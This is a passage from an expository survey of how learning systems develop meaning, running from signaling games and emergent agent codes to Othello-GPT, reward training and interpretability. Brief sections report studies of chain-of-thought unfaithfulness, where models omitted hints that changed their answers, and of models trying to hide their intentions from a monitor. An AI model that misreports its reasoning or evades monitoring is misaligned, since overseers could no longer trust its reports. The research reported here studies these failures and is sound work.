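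Barrett and Zollman simulated 1,000 runs of each game and counted a run as a failure if its success rate was below 80 per cent after a million rounds. The failure rate was 9.6 per cent with three states, 21.9 per cent with four and 59.4 per cent with eight, though even the failed runs did better than chance. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that for any number of states and signals, the expected success rate rises on average and settles down. They also proved that the learning process has a positive probability of settling on a code with synonyms (several signals for one state) or bottlenecks (one signal for several states).

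A different learning rule can avoid much of this. When Barrett and Zollman added two balls after each success and removed one after each failure, the share of eight-state runs in the highest band of success rates rose from 40.6 to 88.8 per cent. Rules that gradually give less weight to old experience also helped, because early partial successes then no longer keep the players using a poor code.

In *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* (2025), Shearer reorganises the urns so that the sender has one for each signal, filled with balls for states. The sender goes through the signals in a fixed order, draws a ball from each urn, and sends the first signal whose ball matches the state. If none matches, it stays silent. Once signal 1 is firmly linked to one state, its urn rarely yields a ball for any other, so the sender has to use other signals for the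 other states. Shearer proves that players with this rule, and a matching one for the receiver, reach a complete code with probability 1, for any number of states and any state probabilities, provided there are as many signals as states. The reward is the same in both versions and only how the players store their successes differs, so partial pooling depends on how the players learn as well as on the game.

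### Codes between neural networks

An urn player needs a separate urn for every state or signal, which is impossible if the states are scenes that vary continuously. Neural networks can respond to new scenes, and in 2017 several research groups trained them to develop their own signals.

In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) placed agents in a simulated two-dimensional world with coloured landmarks. Each agent had a private goal, such as getting another agent to move to a landmark, and all the agents shared one reward. At each step, an agent could move, direct its gaze and send one of up to 20 symbols with no preset meaning. The agents came to use separate symbols for landmarks, actions and other agents. They omitted symbols that the context made unnecessary, such as the landmark symbol when there was only one landmark. The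 symbol for going somewhere usually came first, because the listener could then start moving before it received the destination. When the agents couldn't send symbols, they pointed to places, or guided or pushed one another.

The agents had much more than a score to learn from. Mordatch and Abbeel calculated how each change in the weights would affect the reward by working backwards through a complete model of the simulated world. They also rewarded agents for predicting each other's goals, which encourages clear signals, and penalised them for using a large vocabulary. All the agents had the same weights, so every listener was a copy of the speaker.

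In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) trained two agents with the policy-gradient rule and a reward that depended only on the final answer. Their game has 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. A-BOT sees an object, such as a green dotted square. Q-BOT doesn't see it but has a task, such as finding out its colour and style. Q-BOT sends a symbol and A-BOT replies with one. After a second exchange, Q-BOT guesses the two attributes. Each agent receives 1 if both guesses are right and −10 otherwise.

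The researchers wanted to know whether the code would be compositional, that is, whether the meaning of a message would follow from the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. They trained the agents on 80 per cent of the objects and tested them on the rest.

| Q-BOT's symbols | A-BOT's symbols | A-BOT's memory | Code the agents learned | Objects not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
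| 64 | 64 | Kept between rounds | Pairs of symbols that each identify a whole object | 25.6% success |
| 3 | 12 | Kept between rounds | Symbols whose use varies with the task and the round | Better, but failures on new combinations |
| 3 | 4 | Erased between rounds | One symbol for each attribute, and one for each of its values | Symbols keep their use, with some wrong guesses |

With 64 symbols, A-BOT mostly ignored the questions. It seemed to look up each object in a codebook, sending, for example, 14 and then 31 for a red filled triangle. The codebook had no entries for new objects, so the agents usually failed on them. The agents also didn't assign one symbol to each value when Q-BOT had three symbols and A-BOT had twelve, even though these numbers matched the objects' three attributes and twelve values. Individual symbols acquired stable uses only after Kottur and colleagues cut A-BOT's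 vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. Q-BOT then used X to ask about colour, and A-BOT answered with 1 if the object was blue. When the agents got a new object wrong, they still gave a value of the right attribute, such as a different colour from the correct one.

In all three versions, the agents earned nearly the maximum reward in training. The reward depended only on Q-BOT's guess, so the agents could earn as much with a codebook as with questions and answers. Limits on vocabulary and memory led them to use questions and answers by leaving too little room for a codebook. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) cites similar findings that too narrow a channel prevented compositional codes and too much capacity let networks memorise whole messages.

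A message can also have meaningful parts for the sender but not for the receiver. In Freeborn's example, two senders describe a professor's clothes. One signals "dress" or "suit" and the other signals "red" or "blue", which gives four possible outfits. In the standard model, the receiver reacts only to the pair of signals, as if it had one urn for "dress, red" and an unrelated one for "dress, blue". It therefore learns nothing about blue dresses from its success with red ones. If the colour signal is lost, the receiver can't use "dress" alone, whereas a person would still know to expect a dress. To fix this, Freeborn proposes a receiver that learns from each part of the message separately, which can be a simple neural network. He also presents another receiver that learns from all the available information. He notes that people in experiments readily use the parts of a signal to interpret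 new messages.

### A shared code for something else

Kottur's agents received colour, shape and style as separate inputs. Agents that are given pictures instead may base their code on something that people wouldn't think to look for. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, studied referential games, in which a receiver has to pick out the picture that the sender's signal refers to. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) describes the study as a test of whether such codes capture concepts or rely on low-level information in the pixels. Successful agents developed internal representations of the pictures that matched each other almost perfectly but didn't capture the conceptual properties of the objects shown.

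Suppose the receiver must choose between a picture of a dog and one of a bus. If the dog picture is brighter, a signal for "the brighter one" works just as well as a signal for "dog". An onlooker who saw several successful rounds with dogs might translate the signal as "dog", although the agents would behave the same way if equally bright pictures of lamps replaced the dogs. The agents' agreement on a signal can't rule out this mistranslation, because they could also agree on a signal for brightness.

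*Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* cautions that agents in experiments of this type usually receive their pictures through a fixed network that researchers trained beforehand. The results therefore show how the code relates to that network's output, but not what agents would learn to see if their vision developed together with the code.

Many newer studies use large language models as the players. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) studies models whose weights stay fixed, so they can adapt only by reasoning about earlier rounds in their input. It also describes a 2025 experiment in which language models passed an invented code from one generation of players to the next. At first each signal named a whole object, but over the generations the codes developed reusable parts. Language models have already learned from human text, which also combines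 reusable parts. The experiment therefore supports the idea that passing on a code favours such parts, but it provides little evidence about what reward can produce in a network that starts without language.

### Rewarding agents for following English

An agent that has to follow English doesn't need to agree on a code, because people have already settled how they use the words, but it still has to learn what the words refer to. Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017), in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, trained an agent that receives an image of what is in front of it and a written instruction, such as "pick the pink striped ladder". In the basic task, the agent starts in a room with two objects and gets a reward of 1 for walking up to the right one and −1 for the wrong one. The 59 instruction words refer to shapes, colours, patterns, and relative size and shade.

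With reward alone, the agent learned nothing, even after millions of episodes. An episode could last up to 300 steps and gave only one reward, from which the network had to learn to see, to move and to connect words with objects. Hermann and colleagues therefore added tasks that gave it more to learn from. One was to predict the next image from the current image and the agent's action, and another was to predict the words of the instruction from what the agent saw. The agent that learned fastest trained on both of these tasks and on two more that involved predicting rewards and values.

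These additions change what the experiment shows about unlabelled numbers. An agent that learns to predict the next image is no longer model-free. Predicting the instruction also brings the network close to having labels, because the word "ladder" appears when there is a ladder in the room, and the network learns to produce that word from images of the room. Nobody tells it which object is the ladder, but over many rooms the word appears with ladders more often than with anything else. Hermann tested reward alone with one network design and one amount of training, so the failure doesn't show that reward alone can never teach a word.

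Once the agent knew a few words, it learned others faster. Hermann and colleagues taught 20 names of shapes to agents that already knew 20 others, agents that knew only "ball" and "tv", and agents that knew none. The agents that knew two words learned much faster than those that knew none, and the agents that knew 20 learned faster still. This suggests that much of the early training goes into learning to see and move. In *Simulating Early Word Learning in Situated Connectionist Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues later modelled how infants learn words with a simpler agent, trained by policy-gradient methods on single-word instructions. They looked for the conditions in which it developed known human biases.

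The instruction specifies what will earn Hermann's agent a reward. Evan Liu and colleagues reported in 2023 that agents can also learn to read when the reward doesn't depend on language. They rewarded agents for reaching a particular room, and the agents learned to read signs that helped them find it. The signs were useful in the same way as the vehicle's food sensor, because they helped the agents predict which movements would lead to a reward.

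### New phrases, misunderstandings and strangers

Two agents can coordinate perfectly with a codebook that would be useless to anyone else. People expect more of someone they talk to, because they use phrases the other person has never heard, correct misunderstandings as they arise, and talk to strangers without training together first.

Hermann's agent provides good evidence that a network can follow new phrases within a small world. The researchers left about a tenth of the possible combinations of colour and shape out of the training. The agent then followed instructions with these new combinations if it knew both words, even when it had learned only from two-word phrases and had to work out what each word contributed. The wrong object in each test also matched one of the unused combinations, so the agent could not succeed by avoiding familiar objects.

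The agent applied "larger" and "smaller" to new shapes with almost perfect accuracy. It scored well above chance when applying "lighter" and "darker" to new colours, but made mistakes. It also learned instructions in which word order matters, such as "pick the red object next to the green object". However, it had to practise in a single room before it could learn in the layout with two separate rooms.

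*Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) cites an earlier study that found no correlation between how compositional a code was and how well the agents coped with new cases. Agents may therefore be able to handle new combinations with a code that looks irregular to people, although Kottur's codebook suggests that they need a compositional one. A test of new combinations is better evidence of this ability than a measure of how regular the code is.

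There is less evidence on repairing misunderstandings. When Hermann's agent chooses the wrong object, it gets −1 and the episode ends, and it has no way to ask which object the instruction meant. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU could ask for more information in 1972, but only because Winograd had programmed all its grammar and meanings by hand. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* describes a study by Nikolaus that added a feedback channel to Lewis's game, so that the receiver could signal that it had failed to understand. Agents with this channel handled new cases better, although their codes became less compositional. This shows that trained agents can use a request for clarification. A person would also expect the speaker to notice when a listener has confidently misunderstood, but the channel can't help in that case because the receiver doesn't detect its mistake.

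An invented code is hardest to use between players who learned it separately. With $N$ states and $N$ signals, there are $N!$ complete codes, which is 2 for two states and 40,320 for eight. The original urns are not biased towards any code, so two pairs of players that learned separately would have an even chance of arriving at the same two-state code and would rarely arrive at the same eight-state code. Suppose that, with two states, one pair learned the reverse of the other's code and that 99 of every 100 balls in each urn follow the code of its pair. If the pairs swap receivers, each new pair will succeed only about 2 per cent of the time. Argiento and colleagues' result also applies to urns with such unequal contents, so the new partners would eventually agree on a code, but only after many failures.

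Researchers can encourage a code that works with many partners by changing partners during training. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), each round draws a speaker and a listener from a population, so a word that works with only one partner earns little reward. The earlier study cited in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* found that new listeners learned compositional codes more easily than other codes, even when their networks had a different design. Those listeners still needed training to understand the codes, so the result concerns only how quickly newcomers learn them.

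Most of this difficulty disappears with human words, because an agent that has learned how people use "red" shares that use with other English speakers. But in Hermann's experiments the simulation generated every instruction from fixed patterns such as "pick the X", so the agent never dealt with a person who said "grab the rosy ladder" or changed their mind partway through the task. Chatbots can deal with such a person, but they learn from a vast amount of human text before any training with reward.

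## How language models learn from text and then from reward

A program turns a chatbot's training text into numbers before the network receives it, replacing each token with its position in a fixed list. These numbers are arbitrary, like the object codes in DoorKey. If "key" is number 4,821 and "lock" is number 17,350, nothing about the two numbers connects keys with locks.

### What prediction does to unnamed tokens

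Inside the network, each token's number selects a list of adjustable values called its embedding, which starts out random. The simplest predictor looks only at the current token $i$, with embedding $e_i$. It gives every possible next token $k$ the score $u_k^\top e_i$, where $u_k$ is a second list of adjustable values. The formula that turned the vehicle's two sums into probabilities also turns these scores into probabilities $p_k$. If the text continues with token $j$, training changes the embedding by

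$$\Delta e_i = \alpha\Big(u_j - \sum_k p_k u_k\Big)$$

The embedding moves towards the values for the token that came next and away from the average of the values for the tokens the network expected. Suppose that in the training text "sleeps" and "eats" follow both "cat" and "dog", while "turns" follows "key". The updates push "cat" and "dog" in the same directions, so their embeddings become similar, and push "key" in a different direction. The network has these three words only as unnamed numbers, and training has placed them by their relations to other unnamed numbers. Large language models use thousands of earlier tokens and can pick up much subtler relations, but training still corrects them by comparing their predictions with the token that followed.

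Williams's rule for reward uses the same kind of gradient as prediction, but the network picks the token itself. In prediction, the text supplies the right token at every position, and the update always makes that token more likely. Prediction is therefore not reward-only training, even though each right token is just another number. If an untrained network were only rewarded for correct guesses, choosing at random among 50,000 tokens, it would be right about once in 50,000 attempts and would learn almost nothing at first.

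### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that no amount of such training can teach a system what language means. They use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Each pair in $M$ joins an expression from $E$ to a communicative intent from $I$ that people can use it to convey. For example, "Open the window!" is paired with a wish to have a real window opened. Understanding an expression means working out the intent. Training text contains only expressions, so in their view a network cannot learn the pairs from it.

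"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. In its main example, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable and learns to predict how B will answer A, though it has never seen the islands. One day it cuts the cable and takes B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can only reply with the kind of praise B gave to similar messages, and A assumes the praise is sincere. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what "bear" or "stick" refers to.

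Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model of the time, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give usable advice, but that alone doesn't refute the argument, because the chatbots' training text includes plenty of advice about bears and their training goes beyond predicting text. Bender and Koller also anticipated the objection that a large enough amount of text might be sufficient. They replied that people constantly have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many answers. This reply treats memorising as the only alternative to learning meaning, but a network might instead infer from the text some of the structure of the situation that produced it.

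In a second thought experiment, a model has to run a program after learning from all the Java code on GitHub, but never from any program's inputs and outputs. Bender and Koller accept that real code collections contain tests that pair inputs with outputs, and that a learner equipped to interpret these tests would have partial grounding. Ordinary web pages contain similar pairs, such as tutorials that show a program followed by its result. The argument therefore applies most clearly to models that learn from text without such pairs, whereas every chatbot learns from text that includes them.

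### A board behind the move lists

Lists of moves in the board game Othello come close to pure form. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that whether a move is legal depends on the discs across the whole board, not on some simple feature of the previous move.

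In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. It received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. After training, only 0.01 per cent of its top predictions were illegal, compared with 93 per cent before. In another test, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every training game that began with it. The error rate on games with any of the four openings was still only 0.02 per cent, so the network can't have relied on remembering games.

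A probe with a hidden layer read the state of the squares from the network's activity with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for an untrained network. The researchers then changed the activity until the probe gave a different colour for one disc. The network's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could produce that board.

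Linear probes had done much worse, and Neel Nanda and co-workers explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The probes had been trained to distinguish black discs from white ones, but the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, so a black disc is "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes worked well, and simply adding a probe's direction to the network's activity changed the predicted moves.

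The interventions matter because probes can find information that a network doesn't use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) tested smaller versions of the network and found that linear probes could read the board from one with a single layer, but that it didn't use this information to choose its next move, while one with four layers did.

### One model of the game or many local rules

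Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models on Othello. They report that all seven learned the board layout and that their board features were very similar, so the result doesn't depend on one model design.

The network's method of updating its record looks less tidy. In 2024, Jennifer Lin and colleagues described Othello-GPT as "a bag of heuristics" after finding many units that each apply one local rule. For example, a unit might change the recorded colour of certain squares when a disc lands on a particular square and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) found that short sets of conditions on the board could describe about half of the 2,048 units in one layer. When the researchers switched off the units for a particular pattern, the network became much worse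 at predicting legal moves that depend on that pattern, with a drop about five to ten times as large as for other patterns.

Many of the rules read or update the board record, so they help to explain how the record works, although some readers take these findings to mean that the network has no model of the game. The Sokoban agent's plans also grew through weights that each connected neighbouring squares. A rule that determines which discs a move turns over contains part of what a predictive world model needs. The network seems to lack a single rule for trapping discs that applies everywhere, so it may fail in positions that its collection of rules doesn't cover. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during a game and reaches 7.1 per cent at move 58.

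The network's activity also differs between legal and illegal moves. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes that distinguished legal moves from three kinds of illegal ones: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap a disc, and playing out of turn. They also devised a measure that needs no labelled examples, based on how far the activity shifts from one move to the next. Given one legal and one illegal move, this measure identifies the illegal one about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They leave open whether the network uses any of this information.

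The training text made a great difference. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Keyon Vafa and colleagues, 2024) compared the network trained on random games with one trained on championship games. When some of the moves were replaced with other legal moves, the first network still produced nearly perfect games, while the second failed immediately. Championship players avoid most legal moves, so a network trained on their games can do well by relying on patterns that hold only in games like theirs, much like the agents in Suau's corridor. Human writing is also full of habits, so the success with random games is weaker evidence about chatbots than it may seem, though chatbots learn from far more varied text.

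### What the octopus argument still gets right

Othello-GPT shows that a network trained on form can learn more than which tokens tend to follow which. But nothing connects its internal board to an actual board. If we swap every square with its mirror image across the diagonal from A1 to H8, so that C4 becomes D3 and F5 becomes E6, the starting position stays the same and every legal game becomes another legal game. A network therefore can't tell from lists of random legal moves which of two mirror-image squares a token stands for, or that the game involves discs at all. Choe's passive learner would have had the same trouble with mirror images.

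Natural language has a much richer structure, and two studies tested how closely it matches the structure of the world. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) took language models trained only on text and compared how they arrange colour words with a standard map of how people perceive colours. The two arrangements matched significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) tested whether a model could use such relations. They gave language models, including GPT-3, small text grids with one cell marked and the word for its position, such as "left". The models then had to name positions for which they had seen no example. A similar test paired colour names with the numerical codes that computers use for them. The largest model did well after a few examples. It might have remembered colour codes from the web, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated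 all the positions or colours together, which preserves the relations between them. The model still did much better than when they matched words and examples at random.

Once a model has learned how words relate to one another, a few links between words and things can therefore help it connect many other words to things. Bender and Koller accept that a system could conceivably learn meaning from text combined with photographs or other data about the world, so their argument doesn't cover the many current models that also train on images. They are right that relations among words don't by themselves determine what the words refer to.

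Their prediction that a system that learns only form will eventually reveal its lack of understanding in conversation has held up less well. They also protect their argument from some kinds of evidence. They write that if models trained on separate texts in two languages came to translate as well as models trained on translations, this would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Someone who reasons this way can dismiss almost any performance as evidence of understanding, which is one reason the experiments on internal activity are more informative.

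### Reward from preferences and from answer keys

A model trained only to predict text continues the text it is given, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore usually then train it on examples of good answers, and after that with reward.

One source of reward is human preference. People compare two answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r$ that fits their choices:

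$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. The score serves as the reward for the language model, whose actions are the tokens it produces. Developers usually subtract a penalty if the model's probabilities move too far from their earlier values, which helps preserve what it learned from text. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many weights. But the reward model learns what people approve of, and they may approve of a confident answer that is wrong.

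When a task has checkable answers, a program can replace the reward model by comparing the solution of a maths problem with the known answer, or by running tests on code. Suppose the model writes 16 solutions to a problem and four are correct. If a correct solution earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. A common method subtracts this average from each reward and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation, 0.43. Every token in a correct solution then gets a factor of about 1.73, and every token in a wrong one gets about −0.58. A pointless remark in a correct solution therefore receives the same credit as the decisive step, just as a pointless turn did in a successful run through the maze.

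### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported the results of training a model with such rewards and no worked examples at this stage. It began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned to predict text from nearly 15 trillion tokens. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning and answer in the required places.

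During training, the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem raised the score to 86.7 per cent. The model's reasoning also grew longer, and it began to go back over earlier steps. In one example, it writes "Wait" and "aha moment" partway through its algebra, then starts to re-evaluate the solution. The model received no reward for checking itself, so training could reinforce checking only if it made correct answers more likely.

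The model also mixed languages within a single piece of reasoning, which made the reasoning hard to read. The reward did not depend on readability. For its next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company started with a few thousand worked examples and added a reward for keeping to one language. That reward slightly reduced performance.

The model may have learned some of its reasoning and self-correction from its pretraining text, before it was trained with reward. That text included many worked solutions, some by people who noticed their own mistakes. Zichen Liu and colleagues (2025) found similar self-reflection in the answers of DeepSeek-V3-Base, before any training with reward. They also found that answers grew longer during such training partly because the learning method favoured longer answers among those that were wrong.

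Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after reward training. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more of the problems with enough attempts. Repeated attempts can reveal solutions that a model rarely produces. If a model solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is $1-0.98^{256}$, or about 99 per cent. Reward training had made existing solutions more likely and had apparently put a few others out of reach.

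An experiment by Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues (2025) suggests that a model improves more from reward if it already has useful reasoning habits. They trained small models from two families, Qwen and Llama, to solve number puzzles. Qwen, which already tended to check its work and backtrack, improved much more than Llama. When the researchers first trained Llama on examples of these habits, it improved as much as Qwen, even if the examples ended in wrong answers.

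There is also evidence that reward can give a model new abilities. Researchers at Nvidia (2025) trained a small model with reward for an unusually long time on a wide range of tasks. They report that it learned to solve some problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts it had.

How much a model learned from reward depends on how likely the behaviour was at the start, not just on whether it was possible. Before training, AlphaZero's network could have produced a brilliant game by chance, but that wouldn't have shown that it could play. DeepSeek's model already solved about one AIME problem in six before reward training, far more than random tokens would. Reward seems mainly to have strengthened and combined what the model had learned in pretraining. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reward can make occasional successes dependable, but poor evidence that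 reward alone could produce mathematical reasoning from unnamed numbers.

### Whether the written reasoning does the work

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning looks like a person's notes, but its training rewarded only correct answers and the required format. Writing "let me check this step" could help because the model then checks the step, or because the extra tokens give the network more computation before it answers.

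Kaya Stechly and colleagues (2025) separated the two by training small language models to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of the steps that a standard search program took, and the solution, so a formal checker could determine whether a model's own intermediate steps were a valid search. Models trained on correct records often reached the right solution after an invalid search. The researchers then trained models on records taken from unrelated mazes. These models produced intermediate steps that looked like a search but had nothing to do with the maze they were solving. They still performed about as well as the models trained on correct records, and sometimes better on new kinds of maze.

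This shows that readable steps can be useful without meaning what they appear to mean. However, these models learned a single task from scratch, and their steps were artificial records of a search, which are very different from English reasoning by a model that has already learned how people use the words.

Chatbots can give misleading accounts of their reasoning too. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, added hints to questions and looked at cases in which a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene et al., 2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache recall an earlier finding that a language model's explanation of how it adds numbers has little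 to do with how it gets the result. They compare this to people, who also invent explanations for what they do.

There is also evidence that the content of written reasoning often matters. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into models' reasoning and had the models continue from the mistakes. The final answers changed often on some tasks and hardly at all on others. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that the difficulty of the task determines whether the reasoning matters. A model can answer an easy question first and then add a justification, but when it can't solve a task without writing out steps, those steps must contain information it needs. They found that models had trouble hiding their intentions from a monitor on these harder tasks.

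These results are consistent if the same kind of text can serve different purposes on different tasks. A model may write out a sum to keep track of intermediate results and, in its next answer, leave out the hint that determined its choice. Researchers can't tell which is happening from the text alone, so they have to change the text or the model's internal activity and see how this affects the answer.

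### Concepts that a model is ready to express

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a way of finding internal states that a model could put into words. They start by measuring how a small change in the activity $h$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ affects the final layer at the same token and later ones. They average the result over token positions and a thousand pieces of text:

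$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

To score every token in the vocabulary, the method multiplies the activity at a layer by $J_\ell$, then applies the step that normally turns the final activity into token probabilities. A token scores high if this activity tends to make the model produce it, immediately or later. Unlike a probe, the method needs no labelled examples, because the labels come from the model's own output tokens. The averaging is meant to find activity that can lead to a token in many contexts.

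In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The method detected "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

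The direction for "spider" might already have contained some of the answer "8". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the animals with swapping the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers, as expected if the network first identifies the animal and then works out the number of legs.

The model can also use the same direction to answer different questions. Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when their strength was doubled. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

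These directions account for only about 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in the model's activity for a concept. Yet when the researchers swapped only this part for that of another concept, the new concept moved into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped everything else.

Much of what a model does bypasses this activity. Given a passage in Spanish, Sonnet 4.5 identified the language correctly. After researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in this activity, it identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The network must therefore also hold information about the language in another form, and the model's answers about the passage can conflict with how it processes the passage.

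In a further experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest of these directions at each token, across a range of layers. The model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions about facts, but it got much worse at questions that required an unstated intermediate step. It did far better on maths problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. They conclude that the written steps hold results that the model would otherwise have to hold internally. This supports the view that such steps help produce the answer, at least in arithmetic.

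The method can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might appear together without any sign of which belongs to which. The researchers can't make sense of some of the lists, and the results from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The main experiments used Anthropic's own models. Nanda has repeated some of them on a model with public weights, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on another open model.

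Gurnee and colleagues found this structure in a model that had learned only to predict text, so it doesn't depend on reward. Later training added the assistant's viewpoint. Reactions such as concern for safety then appeared in the model's activity while it was still reading the user's message.

The researchers call the structure a global workspace, after a theory of consciousness in which information becomes conscious when it is available to many brain processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop that theory, see close parallels but also important differences, including that the model has no body and no lasting memories of its own past. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. When they removed the strongest directions while a model described its own stream of consciousness, its language became detached and mechanical. The same happened when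 it described the feelings of a person opening a letter, so the effect is on how the model writes about experience in general and can't establish whether the model has experiences.

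## When behaviour looks meaningful and the structure behind it falls short

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short silent film in which two triangles and a disc move in and around a rectangle, and asked them only to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, mostly as people, and many told a connected story with a fight and a chase. The shapes were cut-outs that Heider and Simmel had moved a little at a time under a camera, so the students supplied the motives themselves.

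Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA (1966) had a similar effect with words. It looks for a keyword in what the user types and fits the rest into a template. Given "It seems that you hate me", it finds "you" and "me" and puts the word between them into the reply "What makes you think I hate you". The reply would be just as fluent with a made-up verb in place of "hate". Weizenbaum found it hard to convince some users that they weren't talking to a person. Researchers now call this tendency to credit a simple program with human qualities the ELIZA effect.

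### What people conclude from a conversation

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) measured how well people can tell a program from a person. They recruited 126 students and 158 online participants. In each game, an interrogator messaged a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. They analysed 1,023 games.

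| Program | Instructions | How often interrogators took it for the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Play a shy 19-year-old who uses slang | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | The same | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Only to convince the interrogator | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Only to convince the interrogator | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Only to convince the interrogator | 21% |

Both GPT-4.5 rows come from the same network weights. A paragraph or two of instructions about tone doubled the model's success, so the interrogators' verdicts can't measure what the weights contain. Interrogators mostly made small talk and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games. Some judged ELIZA human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system appears and doesn't directly measure intelligence.

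Some people also credit a program with a mind while knowing it is a program, which is different from mistaking it for a person. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) asked 300 US residents how capable ChatGPT is of having experiences, and about two thirds gave it at least some capacity. People who used it more gave higher ratings. The two-thirds figure includes anyone who chose a rating even slightly above the bottom of a long scale, so it partly reflects uncertainty. When the Sentience Institute asked US adults more directly in 2023, about one in five said that some existing AI systems were sentient.

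None of these people had access to the networks' activations. Keyon Vafa, who studies what networks learn, says in Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* that when something speaks as people do, we naturally assume it must have a mental model of the world like ours. Several experiments have tested that assumption on networks whose behaviour looked excellent.

### The agent that ran past the coin

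In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a figure starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for the coin. The levels vary widely, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent became good at reaching it, and anyone watching would have said it was trying to get the coin.

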